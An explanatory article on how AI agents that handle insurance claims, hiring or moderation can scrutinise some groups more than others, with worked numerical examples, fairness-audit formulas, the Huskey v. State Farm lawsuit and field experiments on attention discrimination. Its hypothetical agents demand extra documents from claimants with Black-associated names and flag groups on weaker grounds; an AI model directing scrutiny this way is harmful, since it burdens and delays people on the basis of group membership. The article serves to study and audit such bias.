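# Bias in where AI agents direct their scrutiny

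## What does it mean for an AI agent to scrutinise people unequally?

An AI agent scrutinises people unequally when it checks some more closely than others although nothing relevant in their cases differs. An agent that handles insurance claims, job applications or reported posts examines each case before deciding it. Most research on fairness in AI is about the decision, but unequal scrutiny occurs during the examination.

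Suppose two homeowners with the same policy file claims for the same storm damage to a roof, with matching dates, photographs and repair estimates. Only their names differ, one more common among white Americans and the other among Black Americans. The insurer's AI agent pays the first claim at once. It asks the second claimant for proof of ownership, then for the roofer's licence, then for new photographs, and pays that claim in full three weeks later. An auditor who compares only the amounts paid will miss this difference in treatment.

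This example is invented, but a lawsuit in Illinois, *Huskey v. State Farm Fire and Casualty Company* (2022), alleges that the insurer's automated claims processing picks out Black homeowners' claims "for additional scrutiny at higher rates". Bloomberg Law's *AI's Racial Bias Claims Tested in Court as US Regulations Lag* reports that Wynn, a Black homeowner insured with State Farm, says her roof claim took three months longer than her white neighbour's and needed more paperwork and more contact with the company. The complaint relies on a survey of 800 homeowners. Courthouse News reported that Black customers in the survey were 39% more likely than white customers to be asked for extra paperwork and 20% more likely to need more than three meetings to settle.

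Those figures come from real claims, which may have differed in size or kind of damage, so they cannot isolate the effect of race as the invented pair does. Deborah Archer, who led the survey according to NYU Law, is also one of the plaintiffs' lawyers. The two sides were still exchanging evidence in February 2026, according to Haska and Younas's case summary, *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* (2026). The complaint concerns tools that predict fraud and sort claims, which are simpler than the agents described below.

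### The agent loop and where scrutiny enters it

The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent this way: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*). An LLM, or large language model, is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a great deal of it. A tool is any other program the model can call, such as a database search or a function that sends an email. On each pass through the loop, the model reads everything gathered so far and picks the next step. The surrounding software carries out that step and adds the result to what the model reads on the next pass.

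The logged sequence of steps is the agent's trajectory. Xu, Jin and Li (2026), in *DUCX*, who studied agents that answer questions about chest X-rays, write it as

$$\tau = (s_0, (t_1, o_1), \dots, (t_T, o_T), \hat{y})$$

where $s_0$ is the case as it arrives, each $t$ is a tool the agent called, each $o$ is what that tool returned, and $\hat{y}$ is the final answer. An outcome audit, meaning a fairness test that compares only final decisions or their errors, uses $\hat{y}$ and ignores the rest. A process audit compares the steps in between.

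Older automation also checks people, but its programmers usually fix the checks in advance. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which the model and its tools follow paths written into the code, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. A workflow can still leave some choice to the model, for example in a routing step where it sorts incoming cases into those that get lighter checks and those that get heavier ones. But an agent has far more room to treat two similar people differently before reaching a decision, because nobody has specified how many checks a case should get.

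The roof claim shows how much room the agent has at each step of the loop. The agent may open the case, meaning read the full file, or it could pay a small claim from the form alone. It may flag the claim, or one part of it such as the repair estimate, for further checking. Then it chooses tools. A weather database would confirm the storm, whereas a search of the claimant's past claims checks the person more than the roof. If something seems to be missing, the agent can write to the claimant with a question, then accept the answer or verify it, say by contacting the roofer. It can escalate the claim to a human adjuster. Finally, it has to decide that it has enough information and stop.

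The decision to stop checking is the easiest of these to overlook, because the log has no entry for a check the agent skipped. Developers commonly cap the number of passes, as Anthropic notes, but below that cap the model decides when the evidence is sufficient. An agent that stops after one document for one claimant and after four for another has in effect applied two standards of proof.

These choices also affect one another. A flag leads to more tool calls, and each further check may turn up a harmless mismatch, such as a misspelt street name. If each check independently raises a false alarm on 5% of honest claims, an honest claimant who goes through six checks has a $1 - 0.95^6$, or about 26%, chance of at least one false alarm. So a small difference at the start of a trajectory can lead to what looks like good reason for suspicion by the end.

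Such a difference can also come from outside the model. In an April 2026 account of trustworthy agents, Anthropic describes an agent's behaviour as the product of four layers: the model, the harness (the software that runs the loop), the tools and the environment. An instruction in the harness to "verify unusual addresses" could produce unequal scrutiny even if the model responds identically to every name.

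### A definition

Scrutiny is the effort an agent spends examining a case before deciding it: its flags, checks, questions, tool calls and escalations. Unequal scrutiny is a difference between groups in the scrutiny given to cases that are alike in every relevant respect. In symbols, let $S$ be some measure of scrutiny, $x$ the relevant facts of a case, and $g$ and $g'$ two groups. Scrutiny is unequal when, for some $x$,

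$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid x, g] \neq \mathbb{E}[S \mid x, g'].$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over many runs. Language models often respond differently to the same case, so if an agent asks one claimant for three documents and another for none, the difference could be due to chance. The definition covers only differences that persist on average.

It also leaves open what $S$ should measure. A count of tool calls is the obvious candidate, but two trajectories of equal length can serve different purposes. An agent might use four calls to help a claimant, by retrieving their policy and working out the largest payment it allows, or to investigate them, by searching fraud databases. A single total would score both the same, which is a reason to measure each kind of step separately.

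The hardest word to apply in the definition is "relevant". A fact is relevant if it bears on what the check is supposed to find, as a previous fraudulent claim plainly does. A postcode might predict storm damage but also stand in for race, so reasonable people disagree about whether two claims that differ only in postcode count as alike. The invented pair avoids that dispute because a name has no bearing on whether a roof leaks.

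Unequal scrutiny can occur without a biased final decision, and vice versa, though people easily confuse the two. The agent handled the two roof claims differently but the payment was the same. An agent could also take the same steps on both claims and then refuse one of them. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), which tests how agents handle hiring, lending and medical triage, measures the two separately. It counts how often a model requests more information about each group, and describes a gap in that count as "procedural rather than outcome disparity".

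A tool that works less well for one group is a separate problem from an agent that directs its scrutiny unequally. If an address-lookup service has poor records on recent immigrants, an agent that calls it exactly once for every claimant gives them all the same amount of scrutiny, but the quality is lower for recent immigrants. Xu and colleagues separate the two problems in their X-ray agents by measuring the gap in accuracy between groups among cases where the agent used a given tool, and also whether the agent moves between tools in a different order for different groups. Only the second measure concerns how the agent directs its effort. In practice, a poor tool can also cause unequal scrutiny. If the lookup fails for an immigrant claimant and the agent responds by demanding a utility bill, that claimant gets extra scrutiny.

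Tone and explanation are another category, separate from scrutiny. Xu and colleagues compare how often agents' answers use hedging words such as "might" and "possibly", and how often they mention a patient's age or sex, across groups. A curt letter or a vaguer explanation may well be unfair to the person who receives it, but it is not a check on that person. An agent could write to everyone with the same warmth while asking some of them for twice as many documents.

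### Too much and too little

Too much scrutiny burdens the person who undergoes it. They spend time finding papers, hand over private records that others keep to themselves, and wait. Waiting can also cause damage that a later payment does not undo. Huskey, the other plaintiff in the Illinois case, alleges that State Farm took four months to grant part of her hail claim. She also alleges, according to Bloomberg Law, that water from the damaged roof got into her kitchen and bathrooms in the meantime.

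Too little scrutiny is harder to notice, because people aren't told about checks that didn't happen. The agent then misses both real problems and real merits. Whether too much or too little scrutiny hurts a person depends largely on what happens to cases that nobody examines. A closer look is a burden if those cases are approved, but it may be the only thing that can help if they are rejected.

In fraud checks the default is usually to pay, so heavy scrutiny burdens honest claimants in the group the agent checks more. Light scrutiny of the other group lets its fraudulent claims through, which costs the insurer or public fund and everyone who pays into it. It can also hurt honest people in that group, because an agent that settles a claim on the first estimate without reading the receipts may pay them less than they are owed under the policy.

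Moderation involves at least two people, the author of a post and whoever the post may harm. If an agent searches the account history of authors from one group whenever somebody reports them, those authors face more holds and removals for things that go unnoticed in other people's accounts. If it closes one group's reports of abuse after a brief look, the targets of the abuse are harmed. Too little scrutiny can also harm an author. An agent has to read some of the surrounding conversation to tell whether a word is an insult or a joke between friends, and it wrongs the author if it removes the post without doing so.

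In code review, somebody checks a proposed change to a program before it is added. When an agent does the checking, extra scrutiny means more questions and more rounds of revision for the contributor, and a longer wait before the change goes in. Light scrutiny hurts the program's users if the agent misses a security flaw. It also hurts the contributor if the agent leaves out comments that would have improved the work, or rejects a sound change without running the tests that would have shown it was sound.

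### The standard tests of final decisions

Outcome audits mostly rely on a handful of tests. The simplest is equal selection rates, or demographic parity, which requires each group to receive the favourable decision at the same rate. If an insurer pays 90% of claims from one group and 81% from another, the insurer fails the test. The test does not check whether the claims were valid, and Xu and colleagues caution that its result depends closely on how common the true condition is in each group.

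The US four-fifths rule is a looser version. It comes from hiring guidelines adopted by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) and three other federal bodies. A group's selection rate counts as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The insurer above would pass, because its approval rates of 81% and 90% give a ratio of 0.9. It refuses one group almost twice as often as the other (19% against 10%), but the rule compares only selection rates. Four-fifths is a rule of thumb, and under the guidelines a smaller gap can still matter, while a larger one may reflect only small numbers.

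Under the "bottom line" provision of the same guidelines, the agencies usually expect an employer to examine the individual steps of its selection process only if the process as a whole shows adverse impact. There are exceptions, such as when courts have already found a particular requirement unrelated to the job.

The rule's legal future is in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they provide for liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. The office noted that the guidelines were still in effect. By October the EEOC had sent its proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported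 in July that the official timetable projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Researchers use the ratio regardless of its legal standing, and Morla and colleagues report it for their AI agents.

Equal error rates, which researchers call equalized odds, bring in the truth about each case. Among valid claims, the insurer should pay the same share in every group, and among invalid claims it should also pay the same share in every group. With $Y$ for whether a claim is valid and $\hat{Y}$ for whether the insurer pays it, the condition is

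$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, g) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, g') \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

This standard is strict because it constrains both wrongful refusals and wrongful payments. It also requires the auditor to know which claims were valid, and an insurer seldom knows that about a claim it paid without checking.

A matched-pair test doesn't require such knowledge. The tester writes two cases that are identical except for one cue to group membership, usually a name, submits both, and records how often the decision changes. Morla and colleagues extend the pair to six cases, one for each combination of three racial groups and two genders. The cue is the test's weak point because a name that signals race also signals social class, and some names are more familiar than others, so a difference in treatment is a response to all of these together.

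All of these tests can show no bias even when scrutiny differs, as the two roof claims suggest. The matched-pair test is the easiest to adapt to measure an agent's investigative steps, since the tester only has to count document requests instead of payments. Morla and colleagues do a minimal version of this. In one of their conditions, the model may request one more piece of information before it decides, and they compare the rate of requests across the six names. The model then decides without receiving a reply, so they measure only the first request an agent would make, not any investigation that might follow.

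## How can an audit of final decisions miss unequal scrutiny?

An insurer's final decisions can pass the standard fairness tests even if its AI agent checks one group of claimants three times as often as another. Suppose two groups, A and B, file 1,000 claims each, and 20 claims in each group are fraudulent. The agent checks a random 10% of A's claims and a random 30% of B's. Every check finds the truth, and the insurer denies a claim only when a check has proved fraud. The average results are:

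| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 20 | 20 |
| Claims the agent checks | 100 | 300 |
| Claims denied (all fraudulent) | 2 | 6 |
| Approval rate | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Honest claims denied | 0 | 0 |
| Honest claimants checked | 98 | 294 |
| Fraudulent claims paid | 18 | 14 |

The insurer easily passes the four-fifths rule, because 99.4% divided by 99.8% is 0.996. Neither group has any false denials. The hit rate, meaning the share of checks that find a real problem, is 2% in both groups, so the checks on B look as productive as those on A. Yet 294 honest people in B went through a check, compared with 98 in A.

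The test of equal error rates would catch this if the auditor knew which claims were fraudulent, because the agent detects 10% of the fraud in A and 30% in B. But the auditor works from the insurer's records. The agent never checked 18 of the fraudulent claims in A or 14 of those in B, so the insurer recorded them as honest. The records list only the other 2 frauds in A and 6 in B, and the insurer denied all of those, so the recorded detection rate is 100% in both groups. An auditor who trusted the records would also conclude that fraud is three times as common in B, which might seem to justify checking B even more.

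### Missing truth for unchecked cases

Researchers call this problem selective labels. The data contain the truth only for cases that somebody chose to check or decided in a particular way. The name comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which uses the example of bail. The court can find out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Released defendants aren't a random sample of all defendants, so a program that predicts well for them may predict badly for the rest. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists the same problem in child welfare assessment, hiring, financial auditing and social media moderation.

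Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a partial remedy called contraction. The most lenient judge releases many defendants whom a stricter judge would have jailed, and their outcomes supply some of the missing data. An insurer could similarly learn from whichever adjuster or agent checks the most claims, but only about the kinds of claims that adjuster or agent checks.

Who is harmed by the hidden errors depends on how the correct answer becomes known. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes helping a microlender compare a prediction system with its human loan officers. The lender had repayment data only for loans that its officers had approved. It could use this data to check whether the system would have been right to refuse one of those loans. If the system would have approved somebody whom the officers refused, there was no loan and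 so no repayment data to check. D'Amour notes that the visible errors mostly cost the lender money, while the hidden ones harm applicants who should have got a loan. In the claims example, a check reveals whether a claim is fraudulent, so the hidden errors are the fraudulent claims that the insurer paid.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that one common fairness test can't detect a gap between groups under these conditions. The test, equality of opportunity, is the half of equal error rates that concerns deserving cases. It compares qualified applicants' chances of acceptance across groups. If a lender knows who was qualified only among the people it accepted, that chance works out at 100% for every group, so the measured gap is always zero, whatever the lender's policy. The recorded detection rates in the claims example are 100% for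 the same reason, since the only frauds on record are the ones the agent caught.

An auditor might try to fill in the missing answers with predictions. Valdrighi and colleagues work out how far that can distort a comparison. Let $r_g$ be the share of group $g$ for which the truth is missing, and let $\epsilon_g$ be the average error of the filled-in values. For a gap in how common something is, such as fraud,

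$$\text{observed gap} = \text{true gap} + (r_B\,\epsilon_B - r_A\,\epsilon_A).$$

Recording every unchecked claim as honest is a crude prediction that none of them is fraudulent. This prediction underestimates the fraud rate among unchecked claims by 0.02 in both groups, but the insurer applies it to 90% of A's claims and 70% of B's. The true gap in fraud rates is zero, so the observed gap is $0.7 \times (-0.02) - 0.9 \times (-0.02) = 0.004$, the difference between the recorded fraud rates of 0.6% for B and 0.2% for A. The gap appears because the insurer relies on the prediction more often for A, even though the prediction is equally wrong about both groups.

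Developers of medical software do much the same thing, according to *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022). Many models that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, learn from records that count every untested patient as not having it. Unlike in the claims example, the harm falls on the group that is checked less. Doctors miss more illnesses in the group they test less, and a model trained on those patients' records may underestimate their risk.

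How much an auditor can learn depends on what they know about how the agent chose which cases to check. If they know nothing about this, A's 900 unchecked claims could contain anywhere from 0 to 900 frauds, so the agent's true detection rate in A could be anywhere from 100% down to 0.2%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that an auditor in this position can still answer some questions. If accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means equal selection rates, the auditor can sometimes prove that another algorithm would be more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

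Liu and colleagues need stronger assumptions to get exact answers. Among cases with the same recorded facts, the observed ones must not differ systematically from the unobserved ones, and every kind of case must have some chance of being observed. Random checks meet both conditions. An agent that never checks small claims closely fails the second, so no statistical adjustment can show how much fraud those claims contain. Liu and colleagues warn that accuracy figures calculated only from observed outcomes may mislead regulators, including those who apply the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems be appropriately accurate.

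Even random checks give only a rough estimate of the fraud rate when fraud is rare. The agent found 2 frauds among 100 checked claims in A, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%.

### Burdens that leave no trace in the decision

An auditor who knew the truth about every claim could still overlook the 392 honest people whom the agent checked, because the insurer approved and paid all their claims. If each check delays a payment by two weeks, the checked honest claimants in A wait a total of 196 extra weeks and those in B wait 588. Whether the extra waiting wrongs anyone is a separate question, which an auditor can't consider without some record of the checks.

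A yes-or-no decision also discards differences in how the agent rated people. A hiring agent might score one applicant 85 and an equally qualified applicant 72, then invite both to an interview. Morla and colleagues call this kind of effect masking, although the models they tested did not show it in the way their theory predicted.

Xu and colleagues provide some direct evidence that final answers are a poor guide to the steps before them. Their chest X-ray agents more often made repeated calls to a tool that locates findings in the image when the patient was male or older. The researchers concluded that the final answers alone did not predict such differences. Those answers also differed in accuracy between groups, so an audit of outcomes would have detected a problem with these agents, but it could not have traced the problem to their use of tools.

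### Unequal checks offset by unequal thresholds

Two biases can cancel out in the totals. Suppose each group files 1,000 honest claims and the agent again checks 100 of A's and 300 of B's. Of the honest claims in each group, 12% contain at least one harmless mismatch and 4% contain two or more. If the agent denies A's checked claims over a single mismatch but B's only over two or more, it wrongly denies 12 claims in each group. Both groups then have a 98.8% approval rate and a 1.2% false-denial rate, so the insurer passes the approval-rate and false-denial tests at any sample size.

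The biases affect different people, so they don't cancel out for any individual. In B, 288 honest people were checked and then paid, compared with 88 in A. But an honest person who was checked in A was three times as likely to lose the money as one who was checked in B.

An insurer could hide unequal scrutiny from an audit without meaning to. A developer who noticed that the agent was denying too many of B's claims might make it require stronger evidence to deny them, until the approval rates matched. The auditor would then see equal approval rates even though the agent still ran extra checks on B's claims.

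### Withdrawal before a decision

Some people give up when an agent keeps asking them for documents. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 claims, all honest, and the agent asks 100 people in A and 300 in B for more evidence. If a fifth of those it asks never reply, 20 people in A and 60 in B lose money they were owed. The insurer closes their claims as withdrawn, without approving or denying them.

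An auditor who looks only at decided claims sees that the insurer paid all 980 in A and all 940 in B. If withdrawals are counted as refusals, the approval rates become 98% and 94%. These rates still pass the four-fifths rule, because their ratio is 0.96, but an ordinary statistical test would detect the gap with fewer than 400 claims per group. This problem is therefore fairly easy to fix if the insurer keeps abandoned claims on file and the auditor asks for them.

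The same fix doesn't work for people who never file because they have heard how much paperwork to expect. They don't appear in the insurer's data at all, so an auditor would have to compare the claims with an outside source, such as a list of policyholders whose homes were in the path of the storm.

### Records that contain only flagged cases

An auditor may also receive only the cases that the agent flagged for further checking, because those have the most documentation. In the first example, these are 100 claims from A and 300 from B. The insurer denied 2% of the flagged claims from each, so the auditor finds no difference.

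A formula in Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, shows what such an auditor is missing. Applied to the claims, it is

$$\frac{P(\text{denied} \mid B)}{P(\text{denied} \mid A)} = \underbrace{\frac{P(\text{denied} \mid \text{flagged}, B)}{P(\text{denied} \mid \text{flagged}, A)}}_{\text{ratio among flagged cases}} \times \underbrace{\frac{P(B \mid \text{flagged}) \,/\, P(A \mid \text{flagged})}{P(B) \,/\, P(A)}}_{\text{bias factor}}.$$

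Among flagged claims, the ratio of B's denial rate to A's is 2% over 2%, or 1. The bias factor is 3, because B files as many claims as A but has three times as many flagged. Multiplying them gives 3, the true ratio of B's chance of a denial to A's. An auditor who sees only flagged claims can calculate the first ratio but not the bias factor, because they don't know how many claims each group filed.

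Police records cover the people officers stopped but leave out those they saw and let pass. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, explain how this can hide discrimination. If officers stop white people only when they seem especially threatening, the white people in the records will on average pose a greater threat than the Black and Hispanic people. Officers may then use force about equally often on both groups, which looks fair only if the difference in threat is ignored. For New York City stops between 2003 and 2013, an analysis that assumes unbiased stops would attribute 10% of the force used against Black and Hispanic civilians to discrimination. Knox and colleagues put the figure at 39% after correcting for bias in the stops. Their later *Corrigendum* concerns a table with separate estimates for Black and Hispanic civilians.

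Zhao and colleagues found that the adjustment made an even larger difference in the New York data. Among people whom the police had stopped, Black civilians had a 29% higher risk of force than white civilians. After the adjustment, their risk was between about 14 and 32 times as high as that of white civilians, depending on which outside survey the researchers used to represent the people whom officers encounter. The wide range is a reason to treat these estimates with caution. None of the surveys counted encounters, and the researchers describe them as crude approximations.

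The size of a disparity also doesn't establish its cause. Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026), in *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, reexamined the New York stops and found a substantial racial disparity in force under plausible levels of discrimination in stops. But they also found that modest differences between encounters in the chance that the civilian belongs to a minority could explain the disparity, even without discrimination in the use of force. For instance, officers who use force readily might patrol blocks where more minority residents live.

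Records of flagged cases can even make the wrong group look mistreated. Suppose the agent flags only the 20 most suspicious claims in A but flags 200 claims in B, and 10 of the flagged claims in each group are fraudulent. The insurer denies the fraudulent claims, which are 50% of those flagged in A and 5% of those flagged in B. These denial rates make the insurer look harsh on A. But they are also hit rates, the share of flagged claims that turn out to be fraudulent, and the low rate in B suggests that the agent flags people there on much weaker grounds, although comparisons of hit rates have limits of their own.

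Adjusting a system on filtered records can preserve the filter's bias. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) simulated 100,000 loan applicants and kept repayment outcomes only for those a past policy had approved. They then adjusted the approval rule so that, in the remaining data, creditworthy people in the advantaged and disadvantaged groups had an equal chance of a loan. Among all applicants, the rule was still unfair, and it was always stricter than necessary towards the disadvantaged group. Kallus and Zhou attribute this to the earlier screening. If a lender has been harsher on one group, the members it approved are better risks than the rest of that group, so a standard based on them is too high for the others.

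The operator of an AI agent usually has more complete records than a police researcher. For example, an insurer has a record of every claim, including those its agent paid without further review, so an auditor can simply request the figures missing from the formula.

### Does unequal scrutiny eventually show in outcomes?

A sceptic could object that a large enough outcome audit should pick up unequal scrutiny, because an agent that checks one group more will find more problems in that group and deny more of its claims. This is partly right, since the denial rates in the claims example do differ, at 0.2% and 0.6%.

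With 1,000 claims per group, though, that is 2 denials against 6. If the two groups had the same underlying denial rate, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 29% of the time. A standard formula gives the number of claims needed in each group to tell two rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ apart:

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \; \frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{(p_A - p_B)^2}.$$

The two constants correspond to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The auditor needs about 3,900 claims per group to detect the difference between denial rates of 0.2% and 0.6%, but only about 60 to detect the difference between checking rates of 10% and 30%. An insurer that receives 1,000 claims a year from each group would need almost four years of decisions to detect the difference in denial rates, and by then its agent would have checked about 760 more honest people in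 B than in A. More data would not help an auditor who relies on the four-fifths rule, because the ratio of approval rates stays at 0.996.

Unequal checking is harder to detect from final decisions when fraud is rarer. When checks are random and accurate, a group's denial rate is its fraud rate multiplied by its rate of checks. If only 2 claims in 1,000 were fraudulent instead of 20, an auditor would need about 39,000 claims per group to detect the difference from decisions, but would still need only about 60 per group to detect it by comparing the checks directly. If no claims were fraudulent, unequal checking would not affect the decisions.

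Unequal scrutiny is easier to detect when the agent makes mistakes than when it is accurate. Suppose the agent wrongly denies 5% of the honest claims it checks. Denial rates rise to about 0.7% in A and 2.1% in B, and an auditor can detect that difference with 1,100 claims per group. Some of the people wrongly denied will also appeal, which gives the auditor evidence about whether their claims were honest.

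Unequal scrutiny also does not have to show up in a model later trained on the results. Chang and colleagues prove that if two groups have the same mix of characteristics, and people with the same characteristics have the same risk in both groups, unequal testing produces no gap in how well the model ranks each group's members by risk. Gaps can arise when the groups differ in either respect, and the researchers consider such differences much more likely in practice.

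Even a gap that the auditor detects with confidence has more than one possible explanation. The same 2 and 6 denials would result if the agent checked 10% of both groups and B had 60 fraudulent claims instead of 20. A larger sample makes the auditor surer that the denial rates differ, but it doesn't show whether the cause is more fraud or more checking. The auditor can tell which it is from the number of checks, which is 100 for A and 300 for B if the agent checked B more, and 100 for each group if B had more fraud.

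An auditor without access to the agent's log could investigate claims independently. To tell a detection rate of 10% from one of 30%, they would need about 60 proven frauds in each group. At a fraud rate of 2%, that means thoroughly investigating around 3,000 claims per group, nearly all of them from honest people.

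## Why would an agent look harder at some people than at others?

An AI agent might check one group more closely because it expects those checks to be more useful, or because it formed a habit from chance results in early cases and never tested it. Records of past checks can then reinforce either tendency. Only one of the studies below tested language models, and it used a hiring game that involved no investigation. The other evidence comes from landlords, employers, paid volunteers and mathematical models, so applying it to AI agents is an inference.

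### The value of a closer look

Economists use the term attention discrimination for gathering more or less information about a person because of their group. *Attention Discrimination* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2016) combines a model of this behaviour with field experiments. The simpler version of the model in their 2013 working paper is the easiest place to start.

Suppose a landlord can tell from a name which group an applicant belongs to, and has a belief about the average quality of tenants from that group. The landlord can put effort into learning about the applicant, and then accepts anyone whose expected quality is above zero, which stands for the value of turning the applicant away and waiting for someone else.

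Let the landlord believe that quality $q$ in the group follows a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation 1, and let a closer look reveal $q$ exactly. A landlord who doesn't look accepts the applicant if $m$ is positive, for an expected payoff of $\max(0, m)$. A landlord who looks accepts only applicants whose quality is positive. Writing $z$ for $q - m$, the expected payoff is then

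$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,q)] = \int_{-m}^{\infty} (m+z)\,\phi(z)\,dz = \phi(m) + m\,\Phi(m),$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The value of looking is the difference between the two payoffs:

$$V(m) = \phi(m) + m\,\Phi(m) - \max(0, m).$$

The value of information is largest at $m = 0$, at about 0.399, and falls equally on both sides. It is about 0.198 when $m$ is 0.5 or −0.5, and 0.083 when $m$ is 1 or −1. Information is only worth having if it might change the decision, and that becomes less likely the further the group's average is from the threshold.

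The same stereotype can therefore make a landlord look harder at a group in one market and less hard in another. Suppose each look reduces the landlord's payoff by 0.1, and the landlord always rates one group 0.5 lower than the other. In a selective market, both groups' average ratings are below the threshold, and in a lenient market both are above it.

| Market and group | Expected quality | Value of looking | Does the landlord look? | Share accepted | Share accepted if the landlord examined everyone |
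|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective, favoured group | −0.5 | 0.198 | Yes | 31% | 31% |
| Selective, stereotyped group | −1 | 0.083 | No | 0% | 16% |
| Lenient, favoured group | 1 | 0.083 | No | 100% | 84% |
| Lenient, stereotyped group | 0.5 | 0.198 | Yes | 69% | 69% |

In the selective market, the landlord rejects applicants from the stereotyped group without reading their applications. In the lenient market, the landlord accepts the favoured group unread and inspects only the stereotyped one. The gap in acceptance rates is 31 percentage points in each market, compared with 15 if the landlord examined everyone. Bartoš and colleagues prove that unequal attention never narrows the gap in either kind of market, and usually widens it. The exception is a middle case, in which the landlord would accept the average member of one group and reject the average member of the other. If the second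 group is closer to the threshold, the landlord pays it more attention and accepts some of its members as a result.

The attention gap also depends on the cost of looking. A landlord would examine everyone in the table if looking cost less than 0.083, and nobody if it cost more than 0.198. In either case the gap would disappear without any change in the landlord's beliefs.

Uncertainty also raises the value of looking. At $m = 1$, increasing the standard deviation of the landlord's beliefs about a group from 1 to 2 raises that value from 0.083 to about 0.396. This assumes that acceptance is final, as it more or less is when an insurer pays a claim. In the published model, the landlord meets the people they invite, learns more about them, and can still say no. The proofs by Bartoš and colleagues imply that greater uncertainty can then make a lenient landlord more willing to invite someone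 without reading about them first.

An agent checking claims for an insurer that pays most of them is in the lenient landlord's position, so if it expected more fraud from one group, it would check that group more. An agent that shortlists 5 applicants out of 200 is more like the selective landlord, and the same low opinion of a group would lead it to skim their CVs. Checking also takes an agent computing time and uses up steps when their number is capped. But nobody in this literature has shown that a language model weighs the value of a check this way. A model could also produce the same pattern by imitating the people whose writing it learned from.

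### Landlords and employers who read unequally

Bartoš and colleagues tested whether the attention gap reverses between lenient and selective markets. They answered 1,800 Czech advertisements for small flats in 2009 and 2010, and 274 Czech job advertisements in 2012. Each email came from one of three invented men, chosen at random: Jiří Hájek, whose name is typical of the Czech majority, Phan Quyet Nguyen, whose name is Vietnamese, and Gejza Horváth, whose name is Roma.

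Some landlords received only a name and a request to view the flat. Others also received a link to the applicant's website, with a hidden code that identified the landlord. The website had five closed boxes, covering education, job, age, marital status and smoking. A visitor could open only one box at a time, so the software recorded exactly which facts each landlord looked at. Employers received a link to a CV, with "learn more" buttons under its headings. The main results, from the 2014 draft by Bartoš and colleagues, were:

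| | Majority name | Asian name | Roma name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flats: invited to a viewing, name only | 78% | 39% | 43% |
| Flats: landlord opened the website | 33% | 38% | 44% |
| Jobs: invited to an interview | 14% | 5% | 8% |
| Jobs: employer opened the CV | 63% | 47% | 66% |

(The introduction to the 2013 working paper gives 13% for the majority applicant's interview rate.)

Landlords invited the two minority applicants 41% of the time on average, about half as often as the majority applicant. But they looked at more facts about the minority applicants, an average of 1.75 each compared with 1.29 for the majority applicant. The difference was largest for the applicant's job, which 35% of landlords looked up for minority applicants and 24% for the majority applicant. Curiosity about foreigners is an unlikely explanation, since a job helps show whether an applicant can pay the rent. In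 a further set of emails, adding a sentence about a steady job and a college degree to a bare request raised minority applicants' invitation rate by 15 percentage points but made no difference to the majority applicant's.

Employers did the reverse, at least for the Asian name. They were less likely to open Nguyen's CV than Hájek's, even though reading it took one click. Horváth, the Roma name, received fewer invitations than Hájek, so the model predicts that employers would read less about him, but they opened his CV slightly more often. When the two minority names are combined, there is no statistically clear gap with Hájek in how often employers opened the CV. The Czech evidence that minority applicants get less attention in a selective market therefore depends on one name and fewer than 200 employers.

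A German experiment in 2013 provides stronger evidence. The researchers emailed applications for 745 advertised jobs under German or Turkish names, with a link that led to an error message instead of the CV. Employers clicked the link at least once for 81% of applications with German names and 75% of those with Turkish names, a difference that could be due to chance. They replied asking for the CV for 31% of the German names and 19% of the Turkish names, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap was larger for the step that took more effort. Some emails mentioned that the applicant had been looking for work for 18 months, which reduced requests for the CV from 27% to 18%. The size of this drop was not clearly different for German and Turkish names. Employers therefore seem to withhold attention from anyone they expect to be a weak candidate.

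The reversal between the housing and job markets is the most informative result because it rules out simpler explanations. If people just ignored minorities, or found information about them harder to interpret, minorities should get less attention in both markets. But flats and jobs differ in more than selectivity. For example, landlords may have to deal with a tenant for years, and might think minority applicants make better tenants than employees. A survey in the appendix to the published article addresses this last possibility. Landlords expected to be less satisfied with the minority applicants (3.04 out of 5, against 3.57 for the majority applicant), and so did personnel managers (2.96 against 3.35). The survey was small, with about 90 responses from each profession.

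The experiments can't separate low expectations from dislike. In the published model, a decision maker who dislikes a group behaves just like one who expects less of it, because dislike also lowers the payoff from accepting its members. A log of an agent's checks could likewise show that the agent investigates one group more, but that pattern alone would not show what in the agent's model or instructions produced it.

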